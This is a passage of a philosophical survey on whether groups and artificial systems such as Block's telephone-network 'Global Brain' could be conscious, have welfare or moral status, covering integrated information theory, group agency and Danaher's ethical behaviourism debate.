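Anti-nesting principles restrict what a theory of consciousness can say, but they are not themselves theories of consciousness. The table shows what four kinds of theory seem to imply. Most of its conclusions about the Global Brain are inferences, because the theories' defenders had brains, animals or computers in mind.

| Theory | What decides the matter | Global Brain | United States |
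|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Whether information from many sources reaches the whole system through a central exchange | Conscious | Conscious if it has such an exchange |
| Integrated information theory | How much the parts depend on one another, compared with overlapping systems | Depends on small differences | Probably not conscious |
| Functionalism with limits on timing | Whether events happen at the right speed and in step | Not conscious at telephone speed | Not conscious if the limits match a human brain's |
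| Biological views | Whether it has living nerve tissue, or activity physically like a brain's | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, describes the brain as a collection of specialized processors that mostly work separately. In this theory, information is conscious when it enters a central exchange, the workspace, which makes it available to all the processors. If you notice a toothache, for example, you can talk about it, remember it and plan around it. The Global Brain is an exact copy of a human brain, so if human brains have a workspace, it has one too and meets the theory's condition for consciousness.

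List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, concludes that the theory also allows group consciousness in principle. A group would need a system that collects information from its members and redistributes it in the right way. A country's news media and government briefings might qualify. For example, news of an attack soon reaches the army, the hospitals and the banks, and each responds in its own way. Whether this is enough like a brain's workspace depends on details that the general statement of the theory leaves out.

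Christian List doubts that global workspace theory explains experience, and he agrees with Chalmers that it does not explain why information in the workspace should be felt. He grants that group agents, which are organized groups that have aims and act on them, can be aware of things. The FBI can be aware of a clue, and his university can be more or less asleep when it closes its offices over the holidays and responds only to emergencies. Awareness in this sense concerns how information affects what a group does, and List asks separately whether there is anything it is like to be the group.

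### Integrated information

List bases his own answer on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another. Tononi measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi), and List uses a simplified version.

To calculate Φ, one divides the system into two parts, A and B, then holds A's present state fixed and sets B's at random. The resulting uncertainty about A's next state, in bits, shows how much A depends on B. One then does the same with A and B swapped and adds the two figures. After repeating this for every way of dividing the system in two, one chooses the division with the lowest total relative to the size of its smaller part. Φ is the total for that division, so it is low if the system can be divided into two parts that have little effect on each other.

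Suppose, for example, that two on/off switches each take the other's previous position at every step. If you fix the first switch and toss a coin to set the second, the first switch's next position has one bit of uncertainty. The same is true if you fix the second and toss a coin for the first, so Φ is two bits. If each switch instead reverses its own position and ignores the other, Φ is zero.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in real groups. First, departments in companies and states depend much more on their own members than on other departments. Second, if some directors on a board began to act at random, the others would keep it fairly orderly. Third, individual people do most of the information processing. He concludes that a group agent's Φ would fall far below that of a rat or a mouse, so the group would have very little consciousness, if any.

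His first reason is the strongest. The second is less convincing, because a board can stay orderly while its members affect one another strongly. A sensible director who has to answer a colleague's random proposals still reacts to them, and Φ measures that kind of dependence. Nobody can calculate Φ for a state, because that requires a complete diagram of what affects what. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, disagrees with List and argues that groups could in principle integrate enough information to be conscious, although their consciousness would differ from ours.

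Tononi's theory also has an anti-nesting principle, the exclusion postulate. When one system lies inside another, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a Φ of 10, and the pair they form while talking has a Φ of 3. Anna and Ben would then be conscious, but the pair would not. If a device connected their brains so closely that the pair's Φ rose to 11, the pair would become conscious, and Anna and Ben would stop being conscious as individuals. List thinks exclusion would rule out group consciousness even if groups had a substantial Φ, as long as each member's was higher.

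Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe. A large enough election with enough questions on the ballot might integrate more information than any voter's brain. At some point, one more postal vote would then make every voter unconscious, though they would all keep talking and behaving as usual.

The Global Brain makes the difficulty worse. If each telephonist is treated as a switch that is either calling or silent, the network has the same Φ as the brain it copies, because List's version of Φ depends only on how the switches affect one another. A telephonist's own brain presumably has a Φ close to that. A slight difference between her brain and the copied one could therefore decide whether she is conscious or the network is, even though she would dial the same numbers either way. Tononi's full definition is more complicated than List's and might give another result. List allows that a science-fiction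 group could have a higher Φ than real groups.

### Timing and brain waves

Functionalists can also be stricter about what counts as having the same organization. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers by whether they concern what a system does, the procedure it follows or its physical make-up. One objection is that experience depends on physical time. An abstract description of a procedure gives the order of its steps but not their duration, so a timing requirement goes beyond the letter of the usual view that consciousness depends on computation, though Campero and colleagues think it arguably keeps to the spirit of that view.

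Their subject is computers, but the timing objection is stronger against the much slower telephone network. A functionalist who thinks experience requires events on the scale of milliseconds can say that the Global Brain has the right connections but feels nothing. The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness may need such precise synchrony. Schwitzgebel asks in reply whether we would deny consciousness to planet-sized aliens just because their thoughts took hours. List adds that brain activity is intense and synchronized during generalized seizures, when people lose consciousness, so synchrony cannot be enough by itself.

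In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that a different material could copy a brain's functioning exactly. A replacement part will always differ a little in its timing or effects, so functional similarity comes in degrees. For the Global Brain, this reopens the question of whether experience depends on anything neurons do besides signalling to each other.

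Godfrey-Smith's candidate is the slower, more diffuse electrical activity that doctors record as brain waves. He describes an experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues in which fruit flies saw two objects flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies attended to it more, and their brain waves synchronized with its flicker. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on combining waves of this kind with signals between individual cells. The experiment links the waves to attention but does not show that they produce experience. Block has asked why flickering electric lights do not disturb our experience more if the waves matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

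On Godfrey-Smith's view, neither the telephone network nor the United States is conscious. The network has the connections but not the waves. Its organizers could add the waves' effects to everyone's list, so that people dialled as if there were waves, but that would only model the waves, and he requires real ones. He does not require living cells, so an artificial system with the right kind of physical activity might qualify. A stricter biological view would require living nerve tissue. The Global Brain has that tissue in the telephonists' heads, but no single nervous system connects it all.

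In his paper, Schwitzgebel complained that philosophers who favoured biology had not said which feature of neurons mattered. Godfrey-Smith has since given a definite answer, and biological views have prominent defenders. In a more recent draft, *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel names Godfrey-Smith, Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth among theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all.

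A biological view of this kind blocks the argument about the United States at its second or third step, because it denies that behaving like us is enough to make an alien conscious. But it also implies that the antheads feel nothing, however well they talk about Shakespeare, unless their ten million insects produce something like brain waves.

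## Whether anything is owed to a group itself, from 2018

Many philosophers who doubt that nations have experiences still believe that nations and companies act, and that we can blame them for what they do. One is Christian List, who thinks that real groups have very little consciousness, if any. He and Philip Pettit set out the best-known version of this view in *Group Agency* (2011). According to Briggs's summary in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), groups can literally believe, desire and act, and we cannot analyse a group's attitudes in terms of its members' attitudes. On their view, though, no force above the members is at work, and good explanations of what a group does still refer to what its members think and do.

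### A company that disagrees with its directors

A small vote shows how a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments. Suppose a company that makes heaters has three directors. It will recall a heater if and only if the heater has a fault and that kind of fault could start a fire. The directors vote on both conditions and on the recall.

| | Does the heater have the fault? | Could such a fault start a fire? | Should the company recall it? |
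|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Jan | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because most directors accept each condition for a recall and most reject the recall. The company therefore needs a procedure other than majority voting on every question. If it votes only on the two conditions and applies its rule to the results, it will recall the heater, although two of its three directors think it should not. If there were three conditions and each director rejected a different one, the company would order a recall that all three opposed. To know what the company has decided, we would need to know how it makes decisions as well as what its directors think about the recall.

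In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins reports List and Pettit's three conditions for blame. An agent must face a choice in which it could do right or wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and control which option it takes. Suppose the company records all three majority votes but leaves the heater on sale, and a house burns down. Ruth voted for the recall, and Omar and Jan each made an honest mistake about a different point. The company seems more to blame than any of its directors, because it had concluded that the heater was faulty and that the fault could start a fire, yet it kept selling the heater.

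This does not settle whether anyone could wrong the company. Blame concerns what a thing does, while moral status concerns what others may do to it. Nobody blames a rabbit, yet many people think rabbits matter morally. A company might be the reverse, an agent we can blame but that has no welfare of its own. List and Pettit think so. They hold that something is good only if it is good for human beings or other sentient creatures, and they would give groups more limited legal rights than individuals. A company's right to own property, for example, can be justified entirely by people's interests.

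Collins finds their case for this weak. They point out that individuals create and organize groups, and say that the case for or against equal rights belongs in the reasoning of individuals. Collins replies that parents create children, yet children's rights do not depend only on what their parents think.

### Goldman Sachs's vote and Oxford's promise

Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, start from four examples. If Goldman Sachs demanded the vote because it too is subject to the law, we would think its demand misguided. Standard Oil had no right to life that could have stopped the courts from breaking it up. But someone who promises the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme by October, and then does nothing, seems to wrong the university. And a successful lawyer who grew up happily in an orphanage seems to owe it some gratitude when it runs out of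 money. Organizations therefore appear to have some, but not all, of the claims that people have.

One explanation is that we owe these things to the members. Lovett and Riedener reject it because the debts do not match what we owe the members. The promise to Oxford still stands even if all the staff who accepted it have left. The orphanage's staff may only have been doing their jobs, which on the usual view creates no debt of gratitude. The lawyer also could not repay the orphanage by sending flowers to its staff.

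Perhaps, then, organizations have moral status because of their own properties. Lovett and Riedener first consider rational agency. Breaking a promise to a rational agent interferes with its agency, which would explain Oxford's claim. But on this view, Standard Oil would have had a weighty right to life, because breaking it up ended its agency, and by similar reasoning Goldman Sachs would have a right to vote.

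Lovett and Riedener next consider welfare, which a thing has if its life can go better or worse for it. If organizations have welfare, then dissolving them or denying them the vote can harm them, and they again have all the claims that people have. If they have no welfare, they have no claims, and Oxford loses its claim too. One could combine the two accounts by saying that agency gives a thing claims to promises and gratitude, while only welfare gives it rights to life and the vote. Lovett and Riedener call this ad hoc, because ending an agent's existence impairs its agency at least as much as breaking a promise to it does.

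They conclude that organizations have no moral status. On their view, when we seem to owe something to an organization, we owe it to the people in it, who have an interest in taking part in something that succeeds. They use a theory on which a person has a claim on you when their legitimate interest in what you do far outweighs the opposing legitimate interests. Breaking a promise to Oxford makes the university less able to act, which damages the interest of everyone who willingly works there. New staff have the same interest, so you still owe the university what you promised after the old staff leave. Goldman's bankers might like their bank to have a vote, but everyone else's interest in not letting banks vote outweighs theirs.

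That last step also helps the other side. If the public's interest outweighs the bankers' wish for a vote, it presumably outweighs the bank's wish too. So someone who believes Goldman has welfare can deny it the vote without denying it moral status. The breakup of Standard Oil is harder to explain this way, because we do not kill people for sharp business practice. A defender of group welfare would have to add that a company's survival matters much less than a person's.

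Much therefore depends on whether organizations have welfare. Lovett and Riedener assume that they do not, because organizations are not phenomenally conscious and, in their view, only conscious things have welfare. A functionalist can accept this about Oxford but not about the Global Brain. If the Global Brain feels what a human feels, it has welfare by Lovett and Riedener's standard. They say that John D. Rockefeller had a right to life and Standard Oil did not, because only Rockefeller had welfare. The Global Brain would resemble Rockefeller in this respect.

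If the Global Brain feels nothing, only its members' interests would count, and these might give us no reason to keep it going. Lovett and Riedener hold that taking part in a group's activity benefits only people who do so willingly. An enslaved chef does not benefit in this way from the restaurant's success, and neither does a telephonist who dials under orders and has never heard of the robot.

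### Desires without feelings

In *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, Takahashi (2026) replies to Lovett and Riedener by denying that only conscious things have welfare. Takahashi grants for the sake of argument that no group is conscious. On a simple desire theory, your life goes better for you when what you want happens, whether or not you feel anything as a result. Charities aim to reduce poverty and firms aim to make profits. If functionalists are right that a desire is whatever plays the role of a desire, these aims are desires or something close enough, and satisfying them makes the charity or firm better off. Other theories list several things that are good for people, often including achievement and knowledge, and groups can have at least some of these. Takahashi concludes that groups have welfare on most of the theories that philosophers discuss. *The Good Life &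 Group Agents* (2025), a Syracuse University dissertation, also argues that group agents have welfare.

Takahashi gives the example of a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Its employees and shareholders are better off, but the company loses assets, and we might naturally say the decision was bad for it. Lovett and Riedener would answer that companies have interests only in the sense that plants have an interest in good light, which creates no moral claims. But if Takahashi is right about desires, a company differs from a plant in having them. The disagreement is then over whether getting what one wants can matter for something that feels nothing. Mogensen observes in *Once More Without Feeling* that a seemingly growing number of philosophers doubt that welfare requires consciousness.

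Takahashi also argues that groups might have welfare even if only feelings can make a life better or worse. In Takahashi's example, a car accident has left Daisy unable to feel pleasure or pain or to want anything, though she is awake and can talk. Because she is worse off than before, Takahashi infers that her welfare is now zero, whereas a chair has no level of welfare at all. Takahashi suggests that groups might be permanently at zero too. But Daisy is conscious and once enjoyed her life, so a company that has never felt anything seems more like the chair than like her.

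In another of Takahashi's cases, Ian spends sixty of his seventy-five years in a vegetative state, without the capacity for consciousness. We can still say that his life as a whole was unfortunate for him. Takahashi takes this to show that a whole can have welfare when only some of its parts, in this case periods of Ian's life, are conscious. He therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that a thing has welfare only if it has the capacity for consciousness or has a part that has welfare. Companies meet this requirement because they have people in them. One could object that being conscious for some of his life is enough for Ian to have welfare. Takahashi replies that the objector must then explain why having conscious members isn't enough for a group. One possible explanation is that Ian's conscious periods all belong to him, while a company's employees have lives of their own.

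The Global Brain meets the weaker requirement because the telephonists have welfare. An android that wanted exactly the same things but ran on a computer that felt nothing would not meet it. This is odd, because the telephonists' feelings have no influence on what the robot wants. Anti-nesting principles treat the people inside a system as a reason to deny that it has experiences, whereas under this requirement the system can have welfare only because of the people inside it.

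Collins argues that groups can feel emotions through their members. If her university fell in the rankings, she might feel humiliated as a member of its staff, even though she privately does not care about rankings. She counts this as the university's humiliation if she feels it because of her role and while performing it, and takes up the university's point of view. The university might then have a right not to be humiliated gratuitously. She doubts that group emotions could justify a right to vote, which for humans has more to do with dignity and equal worth.

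The Global Brain would gain nothing from this account, since its members do not take up the robot's point of view and may not know it has one. The account also raises the question of whether one bad thing has happened or two when the university feels humiliated through Collins. Collins says there is only one feeling, which she has as a part of the university and not as a private person.

### Counting the same pain twice

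Adding a group's welfare to its members' welfare may count some welfare twice, depending on how the two are related. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, distinguishes four possibilities. Groups may have no welfare. Their welfare may be a mathematical function of their members' welfare, such as the sum or average. It may depend partly on the members' welfare and partly on something else, such as success in the group's mission. Or it may be independent of the members' welfare.

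Suppose three people have welfare of 4, 5 and 6. If their group's welfare is just the sum, 15, adding it to theirs gives 30 and counts everything twice. Now suppose the group is a firm whose welfare depends only on how many widgets it makes. An epidemic that makes the workers ill and halts production harms both them and the firm. Adding these harms counts nothing twice, because one event has harmed different subjects in different ways. Wiland also thinks that a person's life may go better simply because a group they belong to is doing well. In that case, some of the group's success is already included in its members' totals.

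The harder case is a single feeling that belongs to more than one subject. In *Overlapping Minds and the Hedonic Calculus* (2024), Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo ask whether a pain that two subjects share is twice as bad as the same pain in one subject. If we count by subject, the pain counts once for each subject who feels it, but if we count by state, it counts only once in total.

Suppose you and a friend share the sensations of your left hand, and somebody hits it with a hammer. You are both in severe pain. Counting this as one pain seems unfair, because scarce painkillers could then go to two other people who are only in moderate pain. But some philosophers think each human body contains a vast number of overlapping conscious subjects, such as the whole body and the whole body minus one cell. A large person would contain more of these subjects than a small person, so counting each subject's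 pain separately would have the very implausible result that hitting the large person's hand is much worse.

Roelofs and Sebo favour counting by state, but add that much of a pain's badness may lie in its effects on the rest of a mind. They mention the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, whose brains are connected. The twins seem to share the taste of ketchup, which Krista likes and Tatiana does not. The taste's goodness or badness seems to lie in the liking or disliking, which they do not share. Similarly, you and your friend could share a throb in the hand while each of you had your own fear and misery about it.

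To apply the rules to a group, suppose three members each have a toothache, and together they make up a whole that feels all three throbs. Suppose also, with numbers invented for illustration, that this makes each member 10 units worse off and the whole 30 units worse off. The members share the throbs with the whole, but each subject has its own distress about them.

| Where the harm lies | Each throb | Each member's distress | The whole's distress | Total by subject | Total by state |
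|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely in the throbs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Partly in each | 4 | 6 | 18 | 60 | 48 |
| Entirely in the distress | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

In the middle row, counting by state gives 12 for the three throbs, 18 for the members' distress and 18 for the whole's distress, for a total of 48. Counting by subject gives 60 in every row because the total depends only on how badly off each subject is. The two totals differ most when all the harm lies in what the subjects share, and they are equal when none of it does.

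Javier-Castellanos, who favours counting by subject, objects that pains are bad only because they are bad for someone, so it makes no sense to count the pains instead of the sufferers. Roelofs and Sebo reply that, when minds overlap only slightly, on their view much of a pain's badness comes from how it affects each sufferer's whole experience. This reply does not help with the first row of the table, where all the harm lies in the throbs.

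The Global Brain avoids the problem because its members do not seem to share any feelings with it. The telephonists do not feel the robot's toothache, and the robot does not feel their boredom. If the robot is in pain, its pain consists in the pattern of calls. Both rules therefore give the same total, which is the welfare of several billion people plus that of one more being. The robot might also be happy while every telephonist was miserable. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that a whole with a million small parts could easily be pleased while every part was displeased.

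### Whether the telephonists could hang up

Suppose the Global Brain has the moral status of one human being and will die if everyone puts down the phone. The case for staying on the phone is that the robot would lose its life, whereas each telephonist would lose only time. If eight billion people each gave up one day, they would lose about 22 million years in total, far more than one lifetime. Someone who simply adds up gains and losses would let the robot die. But many people think it wrong to let someone die to spare others a small inconvenience, however many others there are.

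The inconvenience would be considerable, though. At the speed of real telephone calls, the telephonists would need decades to produce an hour's worth of brain activity. Even if the network could run at the speed of a brain, they would have to stay at the phones for as long as the robot lived.

On Lovett and Riedener's theory of claims, the robot could not demand that people spend their lives dialling to keep it alive. Its interest in living would have to be much weightier than the interests of several billion people in having lives of their own. This fits ordinary moral opinion. Few people think that anyone has to give up a kidney to save a stranger, and that is a much smaller sacrifice than a lifetime of dialling.

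The telephonists keep their claims against the robot while being part of the same system. *The Just Soul* (Sebo 2014) argues that your day self and night self can be separate units of moral concern even though they share a body and a life story. In a later talk, *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo describes a day self that does not want to drink tonight and a night self that will want to. He thinks they should look for a compromise and use coercion only as a last resort. A telephonist is much more separate from the robot than these selves are from each other, so forcing her to stay at the phone would need at least as strong a justification. By the same reasoning, the telephonists should consider the robot's interests before they hang up.

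They may owe the robot more than they would owe a stranger if they created it, just as parents owe more to their own child. This applies mainly to whoever wrote the lists and organized the network, and much less to somebody who was handed a phone and an order. Volunteers who had promised to serve for a fixed period would also have less excuse for leaving early.

A brain can survive the loss of one neuron, so one telephonist who walked out would probably do the robot no noticeable harm. The same is true of each telephonist, but if they all left, the robot would die. Any duty to keep it alive would therefore fall on the population as a whole, which could look for ways to meet that duty without keeping everyone at the phones.

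One way would be to pause the system. The telephonists could all write down where they had got to, hang up, and resume the calls a week later. Meanwhile, the robot would be more like a patient under anaesthetic than a dead person. Another way would be to hand the work to a computer, reversing the last stage of Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's story. If functionalism is true, the robot's mind would survive and everyone could go home. Block's doubt about computers that merely calculate what neurons would do is a reason to fear that it would not. In that case, the members would have to decide how much of their lives to spend running something that nobody else could run.

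Köhler's choice between a human being and the Global Brain is also a poor test of the system's own moral status, because the burden on its members is a strong reason to shut it down whatever that status is. A better test would use telephonists who were happy to continue and lost nothing by it. If people still found the choice easy, the burden on the telephonists could not be the reason.

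## The Global Brain as a test of judging moral status by behaviour, 2019 to 2023

Köhler used the Global Brain to test a proposal about robots, not to find out what we owe to groups. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, published in 2019, John Danaher of NUI Galway had argued that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that matters morally, we should grant it the same moral status, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. The robot in the Global Brain behaves like a human being. If Danaher is right, it seems that we should grant the system a human being's moral status, and Köhler thought this was the wrong answer.

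### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

Danaher calls his view ethical behaviourism. Its central principle is that if a robot is "roughly performatively equivalent" to something that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to grant the robot the same status. Two things are performatively equivalent if they consistently behave alike. The match only has to be rough because people also differ in their habits, careers and beliefs. A robot that never fidgeted or sweated could still qualify. The principle applies to animals too, so a robot that behaved like a mouse would have the moral status of a mouse. Depending on which being a robot behaved like, we might have a duty not to damage it, erase its memories or switch it off without an overriding moral reason.

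Danaher takes a rule of method from behaviourist psychologists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner, that one should work from observable behaviour. Despite the name of his view, he does not hold the behaviourist theory of mind that Blockhead seems to refute, on which a toothache consists in being disposed to moan. He accepts that sentience, the capacity to feel, may be what ultimately gives a being moral status. But he claims that behaviour gives us enough evidence to conclude that a being is sentient, and that we have nothing better to go on. We cannot observe another person's toothache, for example, so we infer it when we see them wince and hold their jaw.

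He illustrates this with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that looks and acts like a human but has no experiences. Danaher says that even if only beings with experiences have moral status, we should treat the zombie like anyone else, because outward behaviour is our only way to find out whether another being has experiences, and we cannot have a duty to do what we are unable to do. When a reviewer asked him about a zombie that we knew had no experiences, he replied that this was an "impossible hypothetical", since no evidence could outweigh the zombie's behaviour.

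Behaviour can still deceive us. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. The next day you see him running, so you conclude that he was faking. You base this on more of his behaviour, without directly observing whether he was in pain. If he had limped everywhere and complained to everyone, you would have had no good reason to disbelieve him. Danaher thinks we should judge robots the same way.

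His idea of behaviour is unusually broad. It covers "all external observable patterns, including functional operations of the brain", because a scanner can record brain activity even though nobody can record a pleasure. But he thinks this evidence depends on behaviour in the ordinary sense, because neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in the scanner what they are feeling.

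On this view, a thing's moral status does not depend on what it is made of. Suppose you learned that your spouse of twenty years was an alien from Andromeda with a silicon-based body. Danaher says that if they were still as loving as ever, it would take remarkable cruelty to stop treating them as someone who matters. He says much the same about a spouse whose organs doctors gradually replaced with artificial parts that did the same jobs, an operation like the one Chalmers imagined for neurons.

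### Why a robot dog yelps

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, agrees that we infer minds from behaviour, but asks what kind of inference this is. An analogy between a robot dog and a real one would give at most moderate support for thinking that the robot has a mind. The analogy would also fail for a robot that behaved like no known animal. Smids imagines one that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit and wags its tail like a dog. If the robot dog can feel pain, this robot presumably can too, since it has the same kind of processor.

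Smids concludes that we must be inferring the best explanation of behaviour. When a real dog yelps, cowers and later avoids the person who hit it, the best explanation is that it felt pain. Its moral status does not explain this behaviour. We first infer that the dog can feel and then conclude that it matters morally, because we already believe that beings that can feel matter. Without a belief like this, we could not say why a robot's yelps are relevant and its failure to sweat is not.

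Smids sees no reason to consider only behaviour when we are looking for the best explanation. A robot dog might yelp because it is in pain, or because its designers programmed it to yelp when struck. He thinks the second explanation is far better, because nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and the pain would not improve the product. The robot also lacks nerves and the evolutionary history that real dogs share with us. So what we know about a robot's design and materials can outweigh its behaviour.

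Block had made a similar argument about his artificial body, whose makers had copied our screams and winces. But the Global Brain is a harder case than the robot dog, whose yelp we can fully explain without mentioning pain. The Global Brain's organizers made the robot moan by copying, neuron by neuron, the process that makes a human being moan. Functionalists think being in pain consists in that process. If they are right, both the organizers' design and pain could explain the moan. Someone who learned how the telephone network came about would therefore still need a theory of mind to tell whether the moan could be explained without pain.

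### Shevlin's alternative and Danaher's reply

In *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* (2021), Henry Shevlin compares five criteria for deciding whether an artificial system has moral status of a psychological kind: our intuitions about it, its intelligence, its desires and autonomous behaviour, signs of sentience, and behavioural equivalence. He thinks behavioural equivalence is the most promising but needs changing. In his version, cognitive equivalence, an artificial system has this status to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with beings, such as animals, that we already think have it.

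Danaher replies to Shevlin in *What Matters for Moral Status* and reports that these mechanisms might include, for example, memory for particular past events, the ability to represent one's own thoughts, and an internal system that registers events as desirable or undesirable. Shevlin worries that a crafty engineer could build a machine that passed a behavioural test and did little else. He also imagines a deep-sea slug that reacts to injury like a much more complex animal, but through mechanisms in its skin, with no central nervous system. Many people would hesitate to say that the slug matters morally, even though its behaviour suggests that it does.

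Danaher answers that people can cheat other tests too. They fool lie detectors by controlling their breathing or clenching their muscles, and some can skew a brain scan by concentrating on the right thing. He grants that people would hesitate over the slug but asks whether they would be justified. Some people with congenital hydrocephalus lack brain structures that most of us have, yet behave relatively normally, and he finds it hard to accept that we should disregard their moral status. Treating the slug differently would require assuming what Shevlin set out to show, that its inner mechanisms matter more than its behaviour.

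Danaher also denies that the two kinds of evidence are separate. Scientists learned what a region of the brain does by observing how people's behaviour changed after damage to it, which they could not have worked out just by looking at slices of it under a microscope. He admits that this leaves a puzzle about how we got started, since we also need assumptions about what is going on inside people to interpret their behaviour. He suspects that each of us began with our own experiences and noticed which behaviour went with them.

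We may first learn what a mechanism does by observing behaviour, but evidence about the mechanism can later override behaviour. Doctors learned what a heart attack looks like on a monitor by testing patients who had symptoms, and they can now trust the monitor even when a patient feels fine. Similarly, we might learn from humans and animals which mechanisms go with pain, and then doubt that a slug with none of them feels pain, even if it behaves as if it does. Shevlin suggests in a note that Danaher might accept such explanations and restate them as predictions about behaviour. In that case the two would hardly disagree, but "ethical behaviourism" would be a misleading name for Danaher's view.

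Blockhead and the slug both do badly by Shevlin's criterion of cognitive equivalence, but the Global Brain does very well. It copies a human brain neuron by neuron, so it has all of our cognitive mechanisms if we identify those mechanisms by what they do. Someone who doubts that the Global Brain matters morally therefore gains little by switching to this criterion.

Danaher had called his argument "strictly agnostic" about what gives a being moral status, but he conceded to Smids that it could not be. He needs to assume that the basis is mental, though he thinks his method will work whichever mental property it turns out to be. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, considered several proposals for discussing robot rights without the standard conditions for moral status, including methodological behaviourism. He found the proposals unmotivated and their consequences highly problematic.

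### Moral status without a theory of mind

Danaher's approach is attractive partly because it seems to let us decide how to treat robots while philosophers still disagree about minds. Köhler uses "minimalism" for any view that tries to give a sufficient condition for granting moral status without taking a position in the philosophy of mind. Köhler sets two requirements for a plausible minimalist view. We must be able to tell whether something meets the condition without knowing whether it has a mind, and the view's implications for particular cases must be plausible without relying on assumptions about minds.

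A rule that grants moral status to everything that feels pain fails the first requirement, while one that grants it to everything heavier than a kilogram passes, since we can apply it with a set of scales. But the weight rule is absurd. Someone might defend it by claiming that everything over a kilogram has a mind. That would make it sound less absurd, but only by relying on a theory of mind, so the rule would fail the second requirement.

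Köhler sets aside views, such as those based on Luciano Floridi's information ethics, that would give moral status to a great many things most people think lack it. He focuses on ethical behaviourism and ethical relationism, the view that a thing's moral status depends on how it appears to us and how we relate to it. He considers these the most promising forms of minimalism that do not radically change our moral views.

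Ethical behaviourism meets the first requirement, because we can observe what a robot does without knowing whether it has a mind. Danaher describes behaviour as evidence of moral status, but Köhler thinks his view is less modest than that suggests. Someone who holds Orthodoxy could also accept behaviour as evidence of moral status, so long as other evidence could defeat it. The best explanation for this would be that behaviour indicates a mind. But that assumes that the usual signs of a mind in humans and animals are also signs of a mind in robots, which is a claim in the philosophy of mind. Danaher's principle goes further, since it makes equivalent behaviour enough for granting equal status, whatever the other differences.

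### From Blockhead to the Global Brain

Köhler begins with a case in which a boulder is about to crush a human being and their Blockhead twin, which takes every response from a stored list. You can save only one. He thinks you should clearly save the human, and that the twin quite plausibly has no moral status. In his view, the best explanation is that the twin has no mind. Yet it behaves just as the human does, so ethical behaviourism seems to imply that they have the same moral status.

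Danaher's wide sense of behaviour could avoid this problem because it includes inner workings. Nothing inside the twin works like a human brain, so in this sense the twin's behaviour is not equivalent to a human being's. Köhler points out that functionalists deal with Blockhead in much the same way, by requiring the right organization between input and output. On this wider version of ethical behaviourism, anything to which we should grant a human being's moral status also has a mind according to functionalism.

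Köhler calls the verdicts of functionalism and Danaher's wider test "co-extensional", meaning that they pick out the same things. This is slightly too strong, because Danaher offers only a sufficient condition and his method compares new beings with familiar ones. A functionalist might find a mind in Smids's mixture of hamster, lion and dog, even though it resembles no animal closely enough for Danaher's comparison. But Köhler's argument requires only that, if functionalism is true, whatever passes Danaher's wider test has a mind.

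That could be a coincidence. To find out, Köhler uses the Global Brain, a case in which many people disagree with functionalists about whether something has a mind, and looks at what happens to their views about its moral status. The Global Brain works like a human brain and behaves like a human, so it passes even the wider test, and functionalists have to say that it has a mind. People who find this unbelievable would shut it down to save a human being, and they do not think it has a human's moral status. Köhler expects that if a functionalist convinced them that it has a mind, perhaps with the story of the microbe that sees only pointless signalling in a human brain, they would find the choice a real moral dilemma.

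The robot's behaviour and the telephone calls are the same before and after this change of view. If Köhler is right about how people would react, they accept what ethical behaviourism implies about the system only once they believe it has a mind. He concludes that ethical behaviourism is plausible only when combined with functionalism or a similar theory, so it fails the second requirement.

The argument holds even if the Global Brain has a mind. If functionalists are right and it has a mind like ours, ethical behaviourism gives the correct answer about its moral status. But the plausibility of ethical behaviourism would still depend on a theory of mind that minimalists had hoped to do without.

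### Data's missing ancestors

Köhler supports his conclusion with teleo-functionalism and the example of Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*. According to teleo-functionalism, having mental states depends at least partly on what our inner states are for, which depends on why they exist. The job of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. Similarly, a teleo-functionalist might say that a toothache is partly a state that evolution selected because it made animals protect their teeth. Data has no ancestors, so on this theory he could lack mental states even if he matches a human being by every plausible standard of performance.

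Köhler thinks anyone who believed this would also deny Data the moral status of a human being, because Data would feel no pain and have no preferences. So if teleo-functionalism is true, ethical behaviourism is false.

Danaher had considered a similar objection, that robots come from factories and we come from evolution. He replied that people also design animals, by selective breeding, and may soon design human beings by genetic engineering, and that nobody would deny a baby moral status because it was designed. Köhler answers that a selectively bred human being still belongs to the right evolutionary chain, whereas a manufactured robot does not. Köhler's objection is that a robot without this history might have no mental states, not that manufacture is bad in itself.

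The table compares the cases on the assumptions that Data's inner workings match ours and that teleo-functionalists allow mental states only in creatures that evolved. A "no" in the second or third column means only that ethical behaviourism gives no reason to grant the status.

| Case | Human status, judged by outward behaviour | Human status, judged by behaviour and inner workings | Mind according to functionalism | Mind according to teleo-functionalism |
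|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockhead twin | Yes | No | No | No |
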